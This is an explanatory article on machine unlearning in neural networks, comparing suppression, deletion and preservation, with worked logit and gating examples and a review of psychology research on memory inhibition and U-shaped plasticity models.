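# Suppressing or Down-Weighting Learned Knowledge in Neural Networks

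## What is the difference between preserving, suppressing and deleting what a network has learned?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns facts and skills from examples, and some of what it learns may later turn out to be wrong or unwelcome. Preserving knowledge means protecting it while the network learns something new. Suppressing knowledge means reducing its effect on the network's behaviour without ensuring that it is gone. Deleting knowledge means removing it so that the network is as if it had never learned it.

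Developers want to suppress or delete some knowledge for three main reasons. First, facts go out of date, so a model that finished training last year may name a prime minister who has since left office. Second, some training data is personal or under someone else's copyright, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that models may memorise and reproduce it. Third, some capabilities are dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

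### How a network stores knowledge

A neural network is made up of layers of simple units called neurons, named for their loose likeness to brain cells. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports a usage that treats the weights as long-term memory and the activations as short-term memory.

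Training sets a network's weights. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and acquires most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, usually to shape how the model behaves.

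Most of today's language models are transformers, a design that alternates two sorts of layer. An attention layer lets each position in a text draw on the other positions that matter most to it. A feed-forward layer then processes each position by itself, and a common reading of its arithmetic is that it looks things up:

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the list of incoming activations, f is the non-linear function, and the keys k and values v are lists of numbers that make up the layer's weights. The product x · k measures how well the input matches a key, and a good match adds a large share of the corresponding value to the output. Jia and colleagues cite experiments in which individual keys responded to recognisable patterns in text, and each value made particular next words more likely.

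On this reading, a developer can weaken a memory by shrinking the match or the value, but a fact seldom sits in one such pair. The same survey describes work in which researchers blocked parts of a model in turn to trace how it recalled facts. Early feed-forward layers contributed the most information about the subject of the sentence, and later attention layers mainly picked out the attribute in question.

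*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) points out that attention's temporary memory of the current text, the key-value cache, disappears once the model has finished. When a user types a correction into a chat, it enters only this cache, so the weights and the old fact stored in them don't change.

### What each aim requires

Preservation takes effort because the same weights serve many purposes. When developers train a network on new material alone, the gradient is computed only from that material, so the updates can overwrite what the network learned before. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller, 2024) describes this result, called catastrophic forgetting, as a particular problem for networks that must keep learning over time. Preservation methods protect old knowledge whether or not it is still true.

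Suppression deliberately changes how the network behaves on a chosen part of what it knows. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes the goal as a model that may still encode the material but should behave as if it had forgotten it. Post-hoc unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. It may aim at suppression or deletion, and researchers disagree about whether "unlearning" should cover both.

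To suppress or delete what a network has learned, developers usually begin by dividing the data into a forget set, whose influence they want to reduce, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. They therefore almost always measure preservation as well.

Deletion has a formal definition, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the field's terminology, set it out. Take the full training data, remove the forget set, and train a new model from scratch on what remains. That new model is the retraining baseline. Deletion succeeds to the extent that nobody could tell the updated model from the baseline. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard way of making this exact, with two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

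Pr[updated model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the inequality must also hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal and the deletion is exact. If ε is 0.1, then no outcome may be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier with one procedure than with the other, apart from the extra allowance δ.

Probabilities are needed because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so even two models trained without the forget set will differ. A mismatch between the model left after deletion and a single retrained model is therefore weak evidence that deletion failed. The test has to compare the distribution of models that the deletion procedure could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce.

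A model can meet this definition and still classify some of the forget set correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to recognise shapes, with a forget set of one star and two circles. A model retrained without those three still gets the circles right, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Correct deletion should reproduce both results. A model that refused to identify any of the three shapes would seem to have forgotten more thoroughly, but it would not match the retrained model.

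In other cases, deletion requires more than stopping a model from giving certain answers. Yoon and colleagues consider a developer who has trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning that another company's model had generated. The developer could easily stop the model from answering those same problems. But if the reasoning also made the model better at mathematics in general, deletion has to remove that improvement too, because a model retrained without the material would lack it.

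### Why developers do not simply retrain

Retraining on the retain set meets the definition automatically, but it is expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A developer might be able to afford one such run, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that many thousands of people might ask a developer to erase their data. At an assumed 200 million dollars a run, a thousand separate retrainings would cost 200 billion dollars. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, the thousand retrainings would equal about five years of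 its spending. Developers could reduce the number of runs by handling requests in batches, but every run would still mean discarding the existing model and starting again.

Developers who plan ahead can achieve exact deletion with less computation. In a scheme called SISA, they split the training data into portions, train a separate sub-model on each and combine the results. To delete a record, they then retrain only the sub-model that saw it. Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue in *Unlearning in LLMs* that such schemes are rarely practical for modern language models because they need a special training set-up from the start and far more storage.

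For some requests, moreover, nobody can draw up the forget set. Bogen and colleagues use the example of the general idea of how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Unlike a person's medical record, which is an item in a data set, this idea is a pattern that a model may piece together from many documents.

The easiest time to keep unwanted knowledge out of a network is before training, when engineers can still search and edit the training data. Removing unwanted material at this stage is called data filtering. It requires developers to know in advance what to remove, and it doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Retraining applies the same filtering after a model has been trained, but requires repeating the full training run.

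### Where suppression can act

Suppression avoids most of this expense because developers can apply it at almost any point between the training data and the final answer. How much of the original network stays unchanged depends on which point they choose.

A filter can inspect a finished answer and withhold it, or the system can lower the scores of certain words before it picks one. Neither step changes the network's weights. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter against pictures of Spiderman would probably have to learn what Spiderman looks like. The knowledge may therefore remain in the system as a whole even if a developer has removed it from the model.

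Developers can also alter a model's activations while it runs. Some methods that Ren and colleagues survey identify internal signals that are often active on the forget set but not on the retain set, and then suppress them. Ablation, the bluntest version, sets part of the network to zero so that it contributes nothing.

Changes to the weights are more lasting. Dampening shrinks chosen weights towards zero, and further training can make unwanted answers less probable. Because a network stores what it has learned in its weights, these methods come closest to deletion, and some of their inventors intend them as deletion. No theory yet guarantees deletion for the most common of these methods, according to Ren and colleagues. Experimenters have often recovered the supposedly deleted knowledge.

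Developers can also freeze the original weights and attach a small additional network, called a module, that they train to counteract the unwanted knowledge. Lizzo and Heck list efficiency and reversibility as advantages of such modules, and the fact that the underlying weights remain intact as a drawback. Alternatively, developers can put the sensitive knowledge itself into a module and suppress it by switching the module off.

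That second arrangement generally has to begin during training. A developer can design training to weaken old knowledge as new knowledge comes in, or to steer one subject into a known part of the network. The network still learns the material, unlike one trained on filtered data, but its developers have prepared a way to reduce the material's influence.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned two answers to the same question, an old one that used to be right and a new one that is right today. Before it answers, the model gives each candidate a raw score, or logit. The old answer has logit 3 and the new one logit 2. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each and divides by the total:

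P(old) = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) ≈ 0.73

The network gives the stale answer nearly three times in four. We can put a gate on the signal behind that answer. A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal to set how much of it passes.

| Gate on the old signal | Old logit | New logit | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.38 |
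| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |

The two logits are equal when the gate is at two thirds, and below that the new answer is more likely than the old one. Closing the gate completely still leaves the old answer with a 12 per cent probability, because a logit of zero is only a low score here and does not rule the answer out. To reduce the probability further, a method has to push the logit below zero. In one technique that Ren and colleagues describe, developers train an assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtract its logits from those of the main model. If the assistant gave the old answer a logit of 4 and the new answer 0, full subtraction would leave the old answer at −1 and the new one at 2, and the old answer's probability would drop to about 5 per cent.

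A gate with one fixed setting would be crude in a real model, since the signal it weakens may be useful for other questions. Ren and colleagues also describe a gate that the model recomputes from its own activations for each input. This gate controls a correction that the developers added. It opens when the input resembles the forget set and stays nearly shut otherwise, so ordinary answers barely change.

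In the simple example, opening the gate again returns the old answer's probability to 0.73, because the gate never removed the underlying logit of 3. A model retrained without the old data might happen to give the old answer a logit of 0 and the new one a logit of 2. Its probability for the old answer would also be 0.12, so on this question users could not tell it from the model with the closed gate. But opening a gate on its old signal would leave the probability at 0.12, because zero times any gate setting is zero.

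## Does human memory suppress what it does not need?

Research on human forgetting has inspired some methods for suppressing knowledge in neural networks. A person who changes a password has to recall the new one while the old one is still in memory, and psychologists have two main explanations of how people do this. One is inhibition, a process that actively makes the old memory harder to retrieve. The other is interference, in which the old memory stays as it was but newer or stronger memories compete with it and come to mind first.

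Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) explain in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting* that, under interference theory, people forget because they cannot reach information that is still stored, while under inhibition theory the stored item itself becomes weaker. The old memory may survive under either theory.

### Forgetting as a side effect of recall

Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork introduced the first design in 1994. Participants study pairs made up of a category and one of its members, such as FRUIT–banana and FRUIT–orange. They then practise recalling half of the words from half of the categories, with the first letters as a hint (FRUIT–ba__). After a delay, typically 20 minutes, they see each category name and write down all the words they remember from it.

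The practice phase creates two kinds of unpractised word. Competitors, such as "orange", share a category with the practised words, while baseline words come from unpractised categories. Participants usually recall fewer competitors than baseline words, even though they have seen both equally often. This is called retrieval-induced forgetting. Goodmon and Anderson found a gap of 13 percentage points in 2011, and Rowland and colleagues found smaller gaps when they repeated the original experiment with students and then with people recruited online.

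| Experiment | Practised words | Baseline words | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodmon and Anderson (2011) | 81% | 68% | 55% |
| Rowland and colleagues, 72 students | 79% | 45% | 41% |
| Rowland and colleagues, 140 people online | 63% | 50% | 42% |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two gaps Rowland and colleagues found are 0.31 and 0.38.

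The effect seems to depend on competition. In the 1994 experiments it did not reliably appear for words that were poor examples of their category, which are less likely to come to mind when someone is searching for another word. It can also vanish if participants link the words to one another while studying them. With connected prose it can reverse. Rowland and colleagues cite an experiment in which answering some questions about a passage on toucans helped participants answer related questions they had not practised.

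### Forgetting on purpose

In the think/no-think task, which Anderson and Collin Green introduced in 2001, people try to stop a memory from coming to mind. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues (2021), in *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, ran it with 497 students in China. The students studied 66 pairs of weakly related words until they could recall the second word of at least half the pairs when shown the first, the cue. The experimenters then showed them some of the cues, 12 times each. The students were to recall the second word and keep it in mind if the cue was green, and to keep it out of mind without replacing it with another thought if the cue was red. A third set of pairs, the baseline, did not appear in this phase.

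The final test covered every pair, once with the original cue and once with a new cue related to the second word. The figures below include only pairs that the students had demonstrably learned beforehand.

| Cue at the final test | Baseline words | No-think words | Think words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | 90% | 80% | 93% |
| New cue | 54% | 46% | 46% |

The students did worse on the no-think words, which they had repeatedly tried to avoid, than on the baseline words, which they had neither practiced nor tried to avoid. Psychologists call this suppression-induced forgetting. A gap between think and no-think words would not be enough to show it, because practice could have helped the think words.

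In list-method directed forgetting, participants study a list of words, and the experimenter then tells some of them to forget the whole list, perhaps explaining that it was only for practice, and tells the rest to keep remembering it. Everyone studies a second list and later tries to recall both. Those told to forget usually recall fewer words from the first list and more from the second than those told to remember. But when they see the first-list words again, they usually recognise them about as well as the other participants do. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review of how people regulate emotional memories, notes that participants in directed-forgetting experiments choose their own way of forgetting, whereas those in think/no-think experiments are told directly to stop a memory from entering awareness.

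Inhibition is only one possible explanation of directed forgetting. Lili Sahakyan and Colleen Kelley proposed in 2002 that the instruction to forget prompts people to change their mental context, the background of thoughts and surroundings that they store with each word. By the time of the test, their context matches the second list better than the first. To check this, Sahakyan and Kelley asked some participants to remember the first list and then to imagine what they would do if they were invisible. These participants showed much the same pattern as people told to forget.

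### What a new cue can reveal

The new cue in the think/no-think experiment, called an independent probe, is the main behavioural test for inhibition. Van Schie, Fawcett and Anderson (2023), in *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting*, illustrate it with the pair STATUE–PAINT. Someone trying not to think of "paint" might think of "liberty" instead, and "liberty" could then block "paint" when "statue" appears. Alternatively, the link from "statue" to "paint" might weaken. In both cases the memory of "paint" is unharmed, so an independent probe such as BRUSH–P___ should bring it back as easily as before. If people have inhibited "paint" itself, they should struggle to recall it from the independent probe too.

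The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a network with an old and a new answer, where closing the gate cut the old answer's probability from 73 to 12 per cent. Raising the new answer's logit from 2 to 5 would have had the same effect, so we cannot tell from the original question which answer's logit changed. We can tell from a different question, in which the old answer competes with another rival whose logit is 2. The old answer's probability returns to 73 per cent if only the new answer was strengthened, but stays at 12 per cent if the old answer was weakened.

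In the Chinese experiment, forgetting did carry over to the new cue, with a drop from 54 to 46 per cent. Retrieval-induced forgetting can also carry over. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* (Hulbert and Anderson, 2020) cites experiments in which people who had practised FOOD–BREAD found it harder to recall "cherry", another of the foods, even when the hint was RED–C__.

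But recall with a new cue can fall without any inhibition. With the new cues, the Chinese students also recalled only 46 per cent of the think words, despite practising them throughout the session. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice ties a word so closely to its original cue that other cues become less effective. This is a less obvious explanation for the no-think words, since the students were trying not to retrieve them. Still, the independent probe alone cannot establish whether inhibition lowered recall.

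Tomlinson and colleagues challenged the test more directly in 2009 by adding a condition in which participants pressed a key when they saw certain cues. This caused about as much forgetting as deliberate suppression, even with independent probes. They explained the result with a computational model in which a person recalls something by first finding the memory and then recovering its full content. In the model, whatever the person does on seeing the cue becomes attached to the memory and later disrupts the second step, whichever cue led to the memory.

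Van Schie and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate groups for suppressing and for pressing a key. In their first experiment, as in the 2009 study, participants had to work out by trial and error which task went with which cue, and both groups forgot. In their second, the colour of the cue showed participants what to do, and only the suppression group forgot. The researchers propose that people learning by trial and error often begin to recall the word, remember that this was a mistake last time and stop themselves, which amounts to suppression, but they did not measure whether this happened. The second experiment does show that pressing a key is not enough to cause forgetting, which counts against the two-step explanation.

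### Blocking, context or inhibition?

Retrieval-induced forgetting has two leading explanations that don't involve inhibition. One is blocking, in which practice strengthens the link between FRUIT and "banana", so "banana" comes to mind first and interferes with recalling "orange". Rowland and colleagues point out that the usual final test makes blocking easy, because participants can recall a category's words in any order and the strongest tend to come first.

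The other explanation is a change of mental context. When participants see FRUIT at the final test, they think back to the practice phase, where "orange" never appeared. When they see a category they did not practise, they can think back only to the original study phase, where all of that category's words appeared. They therefore look for competitors such as "orange" in the wrong phase and recall fewer of them than baseline words.

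Hulbert and Anderson describe several findings that blocking does not easily explain. Rereading FRUIT–banana strengthens the pair but usually does not make people forget "orange", whereas recalling "banana" does. The amount of forgetting is generally unrelated to how much practice strengthens the practised words. Forgetting occurs even when practice cannot succeed, as when people try to think of a fruit beginning with "wu". If stronger rivals were the main cause of forgetting, an attempt that strengthened no rival should cause none. The context explanation fits these results better, because trying to recall something may shift a person's mental context more than rereading does, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

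Experiments with independent probes have given mixed results. Rowland and colleagues tried to repeat one of the original demonstrations with 67 students and found no forgetting under the new cue (d = −0.05, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.36 to 0.27). The experiment could not rule out a modest effect, and it also failed to produce ordinary retrieval-induced forgetting. Hulbert and Anderson did find forgetting with a different design. Their participants learned pairs such as MOSS–NORTH and then a second partner for the same cue, such as MOSS–DAMP. Repeatedly recalling "damp" made "north" harder to recall from an unrelated hint, while rereading MOSS–DAMP did not.

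Brain stimulation can interfere with the supposed mechanism directly. Brain scans had linked the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, with stopping both movements and memories. Kovacs, Miniussi and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduces conflict-induced forgetting*, had 24 students learn word pairs such as Gallop–Winter, then conflicting ones such as Gallop–Brush. As the students recalled the new pairs, a coil held against the head delivered five magnetic pulses, starting a fifth of a second after each cue appeared. Pulses over the right prefrontal region reduced later forgetting of the old pairs, compared with pulses over the top of the head. In a second group of 26 students, pulses over the matching region on the left made no difference.

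The students learned the new pairs almost perfectly regardless of which brain area was stimulated, so weaker learning of the new pairs cannot easily explain why those stimulated over the right prefrontal cortex remembered more of the old ones. This is good evidence that a control process in that region contributes to forgetting, although the groups were small. Because the final test used the original cues, it cannot show whether the process weakens the old memory itself or only its link to the cue.

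Brain scans of people doing the think/no-think task are also consistent with inhibition. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) reports that activity rises in prefrontal control regions and falls in the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. The effect is not very precise, since people also have trouble remembering unrelated things they saw shortly before or after suppressing a memory. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a review of this research, accepts that the scans support inhibition but warns against treating it as the single cause of all suppression-induced forgetting.

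The evidence for some active control over retrieval is therefore stronger than the evidence that this control weakens the stored memory. Blocking and changes of context probably contribute in many experiments, and a single experiment can involve all of these processes.

### How well the findings replicate

Researchers have published more than a hundred think/no-think studies, and Nardo and Anderson count about a dozen failures to replicate the effect. The largest meta-analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), combined 500 effects from 120 studies. The average effect size (d) was roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Suppression lowered recall by about 6 percentage points with the original cue and by 5 to 6 points with an independent probe. It lowered recognition of the words by 2 to 4 points.

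Results varied considerably between studies. When memory was tested with the original cue, participants forgot more after more suppression attempts, and also when they pushed a memory out by thinking of something else. Such substitution caused less forgetting than other instructions did on tests with independent probes. This would be expected if a substitute thought mainly creates interference at the original cue.

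An earlier meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues (2021) covered 96 effects from 25 studies. It put the effect in healthy people at 0.28, according to Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*. Nardo and Anderson cite a much larger figure from it, 0.66, for healthy people explicitly told to suppress the memory directly. The average was only 0.17 among people with psychological disorders or high scores on related traits, and Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that this was not statistically significant.

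The result in clinical samples is consistent with disorders such as depression weakening inhibitory control, but it could also arise because patients tire sooner or find the instructions harder to follow. A non-significant average of 0.17 does not show that patients cannot suppress memories at all.

Some recent replications found weaker effects than the averages. Wiechert and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, ran a preregistered version online and found no effect (d was at most 0.06). Members of the same team later used an identical procedure in the laboratory and found clear forgetting. Testing people online might explain the difference, but Nardo and Anderson point out that other researchers have found the effect online. Wolsink and colleagues tested 80 people in person, who recalled 87 per cent of no-think words and 89 per cent of baseline words. That difference just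 reached statistical significance, but a second analysis, which compared how well the data fitted an effect and no effect, favoured neither. Suppression did not slow recall.

Selective publication could inflate the averages. Clark and colleagues found no sign of it in most of their tests, according to Niczyporuk, but the evidence in the earlier meta-analysis was mixed. Anderson, who helped to invent the task, is an author of the larger meta-analysis and of several of the supportive studies described here, so large projects that include sceptics are especially valuable. One such project has tested about 4,000 people from 21 countries, and Van Schie was due to present it at a symposium in Barcelona in May 2026. The symposium's summary in the Association for Psychological Science programme described memory suppression as observable but sensitive to context.

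The results may vary partly because participants do not always follow the instruction to keep a word out of mind when they see a red cue, and researchers cannot observe whether they do. Liu and colleagues asked their participants how often they had secretly checked that they still remembered the no-think words, and scored the answers from 0 to 12. People who checked more forgot less, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.21). The 39 people who scored 4 or more showed no reliable forgetting, and the 15 who scored at least 5 recalled more no-think words than baseline words when they saw the original cues. These groups were small, however, and they answered the questions after the memory test. Some people may have concluded that they must have been checking because they had remembered many of the words.

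Niczyporuk finds suppression-induced forgetting more reliable than the better-known rebound effect, in which suppression seems to backfire. In the "white bear" experiments, people who had tried not to think of a white bear often thought of it more once they were allowed to. In the most recent meta-analysis of this rebound, 46 per cent of the results went in the opposite direction, and the average effect was no longer significant after correcting for bias towards striking results from small studies.

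### Do inhibited memories come back?

If inhibition only makes a memory harder to reach, the memory might return with time. Rowland and colleagues cite two studies in which retrieval-induced forgetting did not appear after a long delay, such as 24 hours. Other researchers followed up with people who had suppressed memories from their own lives in a version of the think/no-think task. The participants recalled these memories less well at first, but the researchers detected no difference a few months later or after a year.

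The gap between baseline words and competitors can close without any recovery of the competitors. Suppose people recall 68 per cent of baseline words and 55 per cent of competitors after 20 minutes, and 50 per cent of both the next day. The gap has closed only because they forgot the baseline words faster. To demonstrate recovery, researchers would have to show that recall of the competitors had risen. In the study of personal memories, the benefit of repeatedly recalling a memory had vanished by the follow-ups too. Nardo and Anderson take this to mean that very long delays erase the effects of a single session, whether it strengthened a memory or weakened it.

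Directed forgetting provides more direct evidence that forgotten material can survive. Before the final test, Sahakyan and Kelley asked some participants to think back to their thoughts and feelings when the experiment began. These participants forgot less of the first list. They had not studied the words again, so at least some of the words they would otherwise have failed to recall must still have been in memory.

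## How has memory inhibition been turned into a rule for neural networks?

Building inhibition into an artificial network requires a rule for which connections to weaken and by how much. Researchers who study human memory have proposed one, the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, low activity leaves a memory's connections unchanged, moderate activity weakens them, and high activity strengthens them. Researchers describe the curve as U-shaped because the change in connection strength dips below zero and then climbs above it as activity increases.

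Lewis-Peacock and Norman (2014), in *Competition between items in working memory leads to forgetting*, explain how competition between memories changes their strength. The winner is highly active and becomes stronger. A runner-up, which receives plenty of input but less than the winner, becomes weaker. Memories that do not compete do not change. This would explain why retrieval-induced forgetting seems to depend on competition.

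The hypothesis has some support from individual nerve cells, whose connections weaken after a moderate change in voltage and strengthen after a larger one. To test it in people, Lewis-Peacock and Norman asked participants to hold a face and a scene in mind and concentrate on the scene. On a third of the trials, a cue told them to switch to the face. A program that had learned to read their brain scans estimated how strongly they were thinking of each picture. In a surprise test afterwards, participants were worst at recognising scenes they had thought of about as strongly as the face, and better when either picture had clearly dominated. When the researchers shuffled the brain data between trials 200 times, only 1.5 per cent of the shuffled sets fitted this U-shaped pattern as well as the real data did. The researchers measured the competition between the pictures but did not control it,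 so something else, such as wandering attention, might have caused both the close competition and the poor memory.

*Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating* reports that later scans of people practising retrieval fitted the same curve in one brain region. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* reports more forgetting of strongly remembered competitors than of moderately remembered ones. This supports the idea that competition drives forgetting, but it does not show the upturn in the curve, where very active competitors should start to benefit.

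### One target and three competitors

Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) turned the hypothesis into an exact rule in *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories*. For each pair of connected neurons, or units, the rule multiplies their average activities over the trial to get their coactivity, which lies between 0 and 1. In one simulation, connections between the network's internal units do not change if coactivity is below 0.15. They weaken between 0.15 and 0.4, most sharply at 0.24, and strengthen above 0.4.

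Suppose a unit in the target memory has an activity of 0.9 and is connected to another target unit and to one unit from each of three competitors. We can estimate the changes in connection strength by drawing straight lines between the published points and assuming that the greatest strengthening, 0.1, occurs at a coactivity of 1.

| Connected unit | Its activity | Coactivity | Change in the connection |
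|---|---|---|---|
| Another target unit | 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.07 |
| Competitor with low activity | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Competitor with moderate activity | 0.3 | 0.27 | −3.7 |
| Competitor with high activity | 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.05 |

Weights in this model range from 0 to 1, so a change of −3.7 erases the moderately active competitor's connection to the target in a single step. The most active competitor's connection to the target strengthens slightly.

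An ordinary gradient update would weaken the strongest competitor most, whereas the U-shaped rule would strengthen it. With the usual loss for language models, the gradient for a wrong answer's logit equals that answer's probability. If the target has a probability of 0.40 and the competitors 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, a step of size 0.1 taken directly on the logits raises the target's logit by 0.06 and lowers the competitors' by 0.005, 0.015 and 0.04.

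A gradient update of this kind also needs to be given the right answer, whereas the U-shaped rule uses only the activity of the two units. The U-shaped rule is therefore unsuitable, by itself, for correcting a network that gives an out-of-date answer 73 per cent of the time. The old answer is dominant, so the rule would tend to strengthen it and might weaken the correct one. Some other process must first make the correct answer dominant. Ritvo and colleagues regard their rule as a supplement to learning from errors, but left error-based learning out of the model to see what the rule could achieve alone.

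### A network that pushes memories apart

*A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Norman, Newman and Detre, 2007) describes a predecessor of this model. The earlier model made the inhibition in a network rise and fall regularly, and used the resulting changes in activity to strengthen weak parts of the target memory and weaken its competitors. It reproduced the finding that recalling a word causes more forgetting of its rivals than rereading it does. An incomplete cue such as FRUIT–Pe___ favors "pear" less strongly than the full pair does, so other fruits compete more. It also accounted for why forgetting sometimes carries over to an independent probe and sometimes does not.

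Ritvo and colleagues used a small network to study how two similar memories, A and B, change each other. One input layer represents what the two share, such as both being pictures of barns, and another represents the individual picture. A hidden layer holds the network's internal version of each memory, and an output layer holds an associated item, such as a face or a colour. Signals travel in both directions between layers, and the hidden units also connect to one another. The researchers set the connections in advance instead of training the memories into the network, with six hidden units for each memory, so that they could control how many units A and B shared.

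Inhibition normally limits the hidden layer to six active units, or up to ten if several are almost tied, which keeps the competitor inactive while the network recalls the target. Each trial lasts 200 time steps. Inhibition is steady until step 125, then rises, and from step 164 drops below its usual level. During the drop, the competitor's units can become active, and how active they become depends on how much input they receive. At the end of the trial, the learning rule adjusts the connection weights, which causes a lasting weakening of the competitor.

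The network reproduced the main patterns from three experiments on people. In the first, Chanales and colleagues taught participants pairs of objects that were identical except for their colour, each with its own face as a cue. When the two colours were 48 degrees apart on a colour wheel, participants remembered them accurately. At 24 degrees they remembered the colours as further apart than they were, and at 6 degrees this exaggeration disappeared. In the network, memories that shared none or one of their six units did not change. Those that shared two moved apart, and those that shared three or more moved closer together. The participants' memories never moved closer together, perhaps because colours 6 degrees apart had little room to become more alike.

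The separation takes two trials. While the network recalls A, the units that belong only to B become moderately active, and the rule cuts their connections to the two shared units. The next time the network recalls B, only B's four remaining units respond. The limit on activity allows six, so two new units also become active, on the side of the colour scale away from A. This removes the overlap that made the two memories interfere. B's cue still retrieves B, but with a slightly wrong colour.

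In the second experiment, Favila and colleagues taught people to associate pairs of similar scenes with faces. When both scenes in a pair went with the same face, their activity patterns in the hippocampus became less alike than those for unrelated scenes. Learning from errors should have made the patterns more alike, because both scenes predicted the same face. In the model, activity can also spread from one scene to the other through the shared face, which raises the competing scene's activity from low to moderate.

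The third experiment, by Schlichting and colleagues, varied the order of learning. Participants learned that objects A and B each went with a third object, X. In one part of the hippocampus, the representations of A and B became more alike if participants finished learning A–X before starting B–X, and less alike if the two were mixed. The model reproduces this because a well-learned A–X link carries more activity to A when B appears. Larger swings in the model's inhibition made the memories merge in both conditions, which suggests why brain regions might respond differently to the same training.

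This account predicts that memories should separate suddenly, because partly weakened connections let the shared units respond again, and the original memory then re-forms or merges with its competitor. Cutting the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 prevented separation, although the memories could still merge. Separation should also be one-sided, since only the memory that first appears as a competitor moves. The two patterns should end up overlapping less than they would by chance.

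Ritvo and colleagues cite one experiment in which patterns in the hippocampus separated abruptly, at about the time participants could first confidently recall the right associates. In another experiment, patterns merged at lower levels of competitor activity and separated at higher ones, the opposite of what the U-shape implies. Ritvo and colleagues also set the model's many parameters by hand, used slightly different values for each experiment, and found that far fewer settings produced separation than merging. The simulations show that a U-shaped rule can produce these results, but not that the brain uses one.

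### Networks with forgetting layers

*Catastrophic Importance of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ierusalem, 2018) borrows more loosely from human forgetting. It proposes an "active forgetting machine", in which a second network, the controller, receives each input and switches neurons in the main network on or off, so that each task has its own set. In results marked "in progress", a version with 128 switchable neurons scored 95 per cent on handwritten digits, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary network. Both scored 87 per cent on pictures of clothing.

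Peng, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Active Forgetting for Neural Networks*, put the switches inside the network itself. Their forgetting layer sits between two ordinary layers and gives each neuron in the first a gate, which they call an inhibitory neuron. For a neuron with activation h, the gate is

σ = S(ρ × w × h)

S maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, w is a learned weight, and ρ is a constant that controls how abruptly the gate opens or closes. Most gates start near 0.5, and training moves them towards 0 or 1.

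Two penalties in the loss encourage this. One favours gates that are either nearly shut or clearly open, with a preference for shut. For two gates, it is 0.5 if both stand at 0.5, 0.18 if one stands at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, and 0.1 if both stand at 0.1. The other penalty imitates lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells dampen their neighbours. For each pair of neurons it adds

h₁ × h₂ × (1 − σ₁) × σ₂

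This is large when a neuron with a nearly shut gate is active at the same time as one with an open gate. Training therefore tends to reduce the activity of the first neuron, which the network treats as less important.

The gates alone made the network hard to train because the gradients shrank almost to zero. Peng and colleagues solved this by adding a shortcut that carries the original signal h around the gate σ, so the layer's output became h + σh. This output ranges from h when the gate is closed to 2h when it is fully open, so the gate can amplify the signal but can no longer silence a neuron. Only the rest of training can do that, by reducing h itself.

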